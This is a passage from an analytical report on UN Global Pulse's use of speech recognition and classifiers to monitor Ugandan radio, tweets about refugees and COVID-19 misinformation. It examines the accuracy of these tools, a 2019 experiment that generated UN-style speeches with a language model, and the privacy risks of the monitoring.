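The COVID-19 work came closer to routine use. From July 2021 to February 2022, the lab searched 26 Luganda stations for rumours, questions and false information that might put people off vaccination or other precautions. It sent weekly reports to a committee led by the health ministry, which also gathered material from hotlines, text messages and social media. Radio supplied about a quarter of the weekly submissions. The lab had planned a live dashboard but switched to written reports because its partners preferred them, which probably made people more likely to read the results.

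The software's vocabulary was a serious weakness. Radio speakers kept mentioning new vaccines, variants and local remedies, but the lab could not update the word list during the project, according to the UN Uganda Multi Partner Trust Fund's *Final Narrative Report* (2023). The software could not transcribe the new names correctly, so searches for them failed when the rumours were new. The lab asked for more money to retrain the software.

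The health ministry and its partners were responsible for correcting the rumours. The fund's report is inconsistent about how often the radio work led them to do so. Its results table lists 28 public messages shaped by the radio analysis, against a target of 15. But according to the text, the lab could not monitor this measure because no one told it which submissions had led to messages. The lab proposed instead to count the weeks in which radio supplied over 30% of the rumours. This would be easy to measure but would show only how much material the lab delivered.

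UN Global Pulse claims that the work improved public trust in the COVID-19 response and led more Ugandans to get vaccinated, but concedes that it has no precise measure of the impact. The fund's report contains no evidence for the claim either. The ministry could have tested it by surveying people before and after correcting a particular rumour, in areas that heard the correction and areas that did not.

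### Speech recognition since 2017

Speech recognition for Ugandan languages has improved greatly since the pilots. Researchers usually report word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Because extra words count as errors, a system that gets 50 words in 100 right has an error rate of at least 50%. The table compares the 2017 tool with recent results from *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), *ASR Whisper 51 African Languages* (Sunbird AI, 2026) and *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (Hu, Ouma and colleagues, 2026). Sunbird AI is a Ugandan organisation, and John Quinn, who led the technical work on the radio tool, co-wrote the last of these papers.

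| Source | Speech tested | Luganda word error | Acholi word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis | Radio | at least 50% | at least 40% |
| Diack and colleagues | People describing pictures | 19% | 39% |
| Sunbird AI | Its own SALT recordings | 11% | 20% |
| Hu and colleagues | Mostly spontaneous speech | 16% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Radio phone-ins | 53% | – |

The last row matters most for the lab's task. It shows almost no improvement on the 2017 figure, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2017 figure covered radio speech in general, and phone-ins were the hardest part of it. The new test has only 15 clips, in which people talk over each other and switch into English.

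Hu and colleagues also report that only 13% of the characters in the phone-in clips were wrong. Luganda words are often long because they carry a lot of grammar, and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. In one noisy test recording, for example, the model wrote *bibiri* for *bibili*. A keyword search that allowed for small spelling differences would find many such words, so the newer model could be much more useful for finding topics than its word error rate suggests. No one seems to have tested this on the lab's old filters.

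Much of the progress comes from having more transcribed speech. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on Luganda. Its word error rate fell from 48% with 10 hours of speech, about what the lab had in 2016, to 20% with 200 hours. The recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than radio, so even a modern model would probably have struggled with the lab's original data.

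Speech recognition for Acholi is still behind, and Acholi models can fail badly on unfamiliar recordings. Diack and colleagues' best Acholi model, also based on Whisper, had a word error rate of 39% on new speakers from its own collection but 73% on Sunbird's recordings. The lab would therefore need to test any new model on phone-ins from northern Uganda before relying on it there.

It is unclear whether anyone still uses the Radio Content Analysis Tool. *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019) described it as successfully deployed in Uganda, and the COVID-19 work ended in February 2022. UN Global Pulse also says it used the tool from New York to follow threats to UN peacekeepers in Mali almost in real time, but gives no dates or error rates. Researchers still use speech recognition to transcribe Ugandan radio. For *Sunflower*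 (2025), a project to build language models for Ugandan languages, they transcribed over 500 hours of Simba FM talk shows with an adapted version of Whisper, but they wanted the text as training data rather than to find people who needed help.

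## Monitoring social media for hate speech and false information

Social media posts are already text, so Global Pulse can search them without the speech recognition that caused so many errors in the radio work. But classifying them is harder, because a radio filter only had to find talk about floods or clinics, while a hate speech monitor has to detect a writer's attitude towards the people in the post. A team must define hate speech, get access to posts, collect the relevant ones by keyword and label some examples. It then trains a classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories), has people review the output, and decides who should receive the results. Early mistakes are especially hard to repair, because a classifier can't flag a post that the keyword search missed.

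### Definitions, access and keywords

*The UN's Response to the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Delsol and Trithart, 2023) quotes the UN's 2019 definition of hate speech, which covers any communication that attacks or demeans people because of who they are. False information includes misinformation, which is not meant to harm anyone, and disinformation, which is deliberately false and meant to do harm. Hate speech need not be false, since a true story about one refugee's crime can be used to attack all refugees, and false information, such as a rumour about a vaccine, need not attack anyone.

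In 2016 Global Pulse and UNHCR began to study tweets about refugees in Europe. UNHCR's *Text analytics for online hate speech monitoring and protection* (2021) describes this as the refugee agency's first use of AI to monitor threats to refugees. UN Global Pulse and UNHCR's *Social Media and Forced Displacement* (2017) counted a tweet as xenophobic if it expressed a negative attitude, prejudice or hostility that vilified refugees or migrants. People may disagree about which tweets meet this definition, since one person may see a demand to admit fewer asylum seekers as hostile and another may see it as an opinion about policy. The two organisations do not report how often their labellers agreed.

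The project used Twitter because most of its posts were public. Only about 5% of Twitter accounts had restricted their posts in 2014. Most Facebook posts, by contrast, were private, and refugees themselves might have written some of them. Global Pulse accessed the tweets through an online tool from the company Crimson Hexagon, which collected and classified posts.

Such access lasts only as long as the platforms allow it. In July 2018 Facebook suspended Crimson Hexagon for several weeks while it checked whether the company's government contracts broke its rules on surveillance, and in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data. When access ends, a trained classifier has no new posts to classify. If a lab moves to another platform, the users and their style of writing will be different, so it can't simply continue the old series of results.

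Choosing keywords was difficult from the start. The team first wanted to know what refugees in Greece were saying about shelter, transport and borders, and assumed that refugees wrote most of the tweets sent from Greece in Arabic or Farsi. It collected only 6,341 Arabic tweets over 26 months and 1,483 Farsi tweets over 14 months, and the Farsi tweets were too few to train a classifier. UN Global Pulse and UNHCR suggest that refugees may have lacked access to Twitter or preferred other channels, but concede that poor queries may also have contributed.

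The queries in their annex support the second explanation. The Arabic query misspells "migrant" by one letter, which turns it into a word for quarries. The Farsi query splits a word for asylum seeker into two parts, which the annex translates as "harbor" and "barley". Both queries also contained the correct word for refugee, so they would still have found some tweets, but the small totals are poor evidence that refugees were not using Twitter.

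Slang and coded language make hate speech even harder to collect, because hostile users often replace "refugee" with a nickname or a hashtag. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase Using AI for Hate Speech Monitoring* (2022) describes a related weakness of fixed rules, which can record a hateful term and its context but give only indirect evidence of the writer's intent. A rule may therefore flag someone who quotes an insult to condemn it.

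### What the tweets about refugees showed

Native speakers of each language labelled a first set of tweets by hand, and the classifier learned from these. For Greece, the labels were xenophobic, non-xenophobic, neutral and irrelevant. After several attacks in France and Germany in 2016, the team switched to looking for tweets from anywhere in the world that blamed refugees for an attack or defended them. The table gives the main results from UN Global Pulse and UNHCR.

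| Subject and language | Tweets collected | Share classified as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees in Greece, in Greek | 248,691 | 5% |
| Refugees in Greece, in English | 26,466 | 15% |
| Nice attack, four languages | 3.7 million | 6% |
| Munich attack, four languages | 58.8 million | 11% |
| Berlin attack, four languages | 353.6 million | 5% |

The team discarded its monitor of a fourth attack, near Saint-Étienne, because most of its results linked refugees to Islamic fundamentalism rather than to the attack.

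These percentages are hard to interpret because UN Global Pulse and UNHCR give no precision or recall for the classifier. Let $p$ be the true share of hostile tweets, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of all other tweets that the classifier wrongly flags. If the monitor simply counted the tweets it flagged, the share it reported would be

$$s = pr + (1-p)f$$

The classifier flagged 5% of the Greek tweets. With a recall of 80%, the true share would be about 5.1% if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the other tweets, but only 1.3% if it wrongly flagged 4%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, all the flagged tweets could be false alarms. The gap between Greek and English could therefore come partly from the classifiers. It could also come from the queries, since a query with more hostile keywords collects a more hostile set of tweets.

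The totals for the three attacks are an even weaker measure of public opinion. The Berlin monitor collected 94 times as many tweets as the Nice one in less than half the time, but users in Germany had helped the team add local slang to the Berlin query. Moreno (2019), in *Driving Innovation Inside and Outside UNHCR*, gives a total for Munich five times as large as the one in the table, without explaining the difference. UN Global Pulse and UNHCR conclude that only a small number of people linked refugees to the attacks, but the two organizations counted tweets, and one person can post hundreds. Twitter users were also not representative of the population in age or income.

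Sarcasm was a particular problem in the Berlin tweets. In September 2016, Chancellor Angela Merkel had said in a radio interview about integrating refugees that "drivers are needed everywhere" in Germany. After the December attack, in which a man drove a lorry into a crowd, hostile users repeated the remark. But it sounds welcoming by itself, and the classifier used only the text of each tweet, without the conversation or links around it.

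The monitoring also required a lot of labour. Global Pulse contributed the equivalent of one full-time employee, and UNHCR had to recruit native speakers who knew some programming. The two organisations argued that fast results could help UNHCR answer hostility online, but they describe no occasion when the monitoring led it to do so.

### Somalia and the hatefree platform

In 2018, Global Pulse tested using QataLog to monitor public Facebook pages in Somalia. Analysts used the same tool to sort radio clips, and its name stands for "Query, Assign, Tag and Analyse", according to UNHCR. Tagging by hand is slow, but it suits a language such as Somali, which has few labelled examples for training a classifier. Monitoring public pages misses private groups and messages, where people may speak more freely. There appear to be no published accuracy figures for the test, nor any evidence that an agency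 acted on the results.

UNHCR later built a web platform, hatefree.unhcr.org, with Global Pulse, the UN human rights office and academic partners including the Carlos III University of Madrid. UNHCR's *Monitoring hate speech with data-driven alert system* puts the cost at $155,419 and lists the project as completed. The platform tracks posts almost in real time, combines software with human review, and alerts staff when it detects a crisis. UNHCR tried it on the Rohingya situation in Asia and on the displacement of Venezuelans and Haitians in the Americas.

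The project page gives no accuracy figures, but UNHCR and Copenhagen Business School have published results for a model that the platform probably started from. Jensen, Stoll and colleagues, in *UNHCR Hate Speech Detection Model*, describe a language model that they trained further on 12 collections of abusive posts in English. It labels a post as normal, offensive or hate speech. It scored 90.3% on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences, and had an F1 score of 81% on posts kept out of training. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$):

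$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score of 81% could mean that precision and recall are both 81%, or that precision is 95% and recall only 71%. An agency would use these two models differently. It could trust most of the second model's alerts, but that model would miss nearly three in ten hateful posts. The test posts came from the same 12 collections as the training posts, so they were probably easier to classify than posts about a new crisis.

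The larger doubt is whether the platform covered the relevant languages. UNHCR describes its original model as working in English, but much of the hostility towards the Rohingya is in Burmese or Bengali, and hostility towards Venezuelans is mostly in Spanish. The project page does not list the languages used in the pilots. If the platform processed only English, it would have missed most of the local debate and picked up many comments from abroad.

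Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but to estimate recall they would also have to check a sample of posts the software did not flag, as with the radio filters. This takes a lot of reading because hate speech is usually rare. If two in every 1,000 unflagged posts were hateful, reviewers would need to read about 10,000 to find 20.

The alerts go to UNHCR staff working on protection, communications and advocacy. These staff can publish a reply, warn colleagues or raise the matter with a social media platform, but they can't remove a post themselves. Under "project impact", UNHCR lists only what the project produced, which was one platform and two pilots. It doesn't give the number of alerts or any examples of how staff responded to them.

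UNHCR still includes detecting hate speech and false information among its uses for AI (UNHCR, 2025). Its newer programme on trustworthy information has supported projects in nine field operations, including one in the Rohingya context, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a survey by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

### False claims about COVID-19

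Alongside its radio work, Global Pulse monitored social media for the World Health Organization (WHO) during the pandemic. UN Global Pulse's *Using data to fight COVID-19 misinformation in Africa* explains that the team followed online discussion with a commercial tool. The tool's built-in sentiment analysis was not good enough, so the team trained its own classifier to separate positive from negative posts about WHO.

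That classifier could show WHO where people distrusted it, but not whether their claims were false. Someone could be right to complain that WHO had changed its advice, or could praise WHO while recommending a useless cure. To find false claims, analysts still had to compare what people said with the medical evidence.

UN Global Pulse reports that WHO used the findings to refine its messages and target its campaigns, but gives no accuracy figures and no example of a message that changed. WHO already had its own dashboard, which followed discussion of COVID-19 in 30 countries and nine languages, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had another for vaccines. Delsol and Trithart recommend a more standardised approach across the UN, which would at least make the tools easier to compare.

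### A language model that wrote UN speeches

Global Pulse also studied how easily someone could use AI to produce false or hateful text. In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019) took a language model trained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on 7,507 speeches that political leaders gave at the General Assembly between 1970 and 2015. Given the start of a sentence or paragraph, the model continued it for two to five sentences.

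Training took under 13 hours on rented graphics processors and cost as little as $7.80. On subjects that leaders often discussed, such as disarmament, about 90% of the outputs were coherent and of good linguistic quality. When the researchers tried to produce inflammatory passages, about 60% were acceptable. They had to run the model several times to get these passages because the speeches it had learned from used such diplomatic language.

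These shares are the researchers' own judgements. They did not test whether readers could tell real speeches from generated ones, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the cost of generating speeches than about whether they would deceive people. A coherent passage could still be factually wrong. One sample had the Soviet Union signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, five years after the country ceased to exist.

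Bullock and Luengo-Oroz warned that models that generate text could make disinformation cheaper to produce, mass-produce hate speech and help people impersonate leaders, especially when combined with fake video. They recommended studying the models' effects on human rights, monitoring generated content and working with social media platforms to plan for emergencies.

The technical obstacles to generating fake speeches have largely gone. General-purpose models now write fluent speeches on request without extra training, and tools for imitating faces and voices are widely available. UNHCR's *Hate speech and misinformation are creating real-world harm for displaced people* (2026) warns that AI is intensifying the risks to refugees and aid workers. AI also makes monitoring less reliable, because if one person can generate thousands of differently worded posts, removing retweets no longer stops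 that person from inflating the count.

### Privacy and the limits of anonymity

People who tweet or phone a radio station know that others may read or hear them, but they have not agreed to let the UN collect and classify what they say. A radio remark that a few thousand listeners would soon have forgotten can be stored permanently in a searchable database. Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, who both worked at Global Pulse at the time, list automated surveillance to suppress dissent among the main political risks of AI.

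Government partners could misuse the results of this monitoring. The Ugandan committee that received the COVID-19 rumours included the health ministry and the Uganda Media Council, which regulates journalists, according to UNDP (2023). A weekly list of rumours is useful for correcting medical errors, but it could also show officials which stations allow criticism of them. There is no evidence that anyone misused the lists, but the UN can't control what a ministry does with the information it receives.

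Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis describe Global Pulse's safeguards for the radio work. Only its own staff had access to the data, which they kept on a secure server. They searched transcripts rather than voices, checked audio extracts before using them as examples, and published combined findings rather than raw data. Global Pulse also has privacy principles and a risk assessment tool from 2016, but Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis mention the tool only in a footnote and include no completed assessment for any of the five pilots.

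The rules on deletion are unclear. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis write in one place that the lab destroyed the data at the end of a project, and in another that it discards recordings that contain nothing relevant, which suggests that it may keep the relevant ones. Those are the recordings most likely to harm someone, since they include complaints about officials.

Removing names does not always hide a speaker. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis give the month and region of the broadcast in which a caller complained about a doctor who refused treatment because of a vote. Anyone with recordings from that month could search for the remark and hear the caller's voice. Tweets are even easier to trace, because anyone can paste an exact quotation into a search engine.

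Combining people's remarks protects individuals better, but it can expose a small group. Suppose a ministry receives a report that 30 of 40 callers from one village complained about soldiers. The report names nobody, but soldiers who want revenge would know which village to target. If more villagers called to complain, each would be harder to identify, but the soldiers would have more reason to target the village. A breakdown by language carries the same risk if one of the languages is spoken by only one refugee community in the district.

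The most damaging published criticism is that the UN lacked solid evidence about which responses to false information work best in different places. Delsol and Trithart reported this after interviewing 13 UN officials and outside experts and holding a discussion with about 30 people. Collecting people's remarks without their consent is also harder to justify without evidence that it helps them. Global Pulse's safeguards reduce the chance of harm but do not provide that evidence. To protect small groups, Global Pulse would also have to withhold some results from its partners, for example by merging villages into larger areas and leaving out languages that identify a single community.
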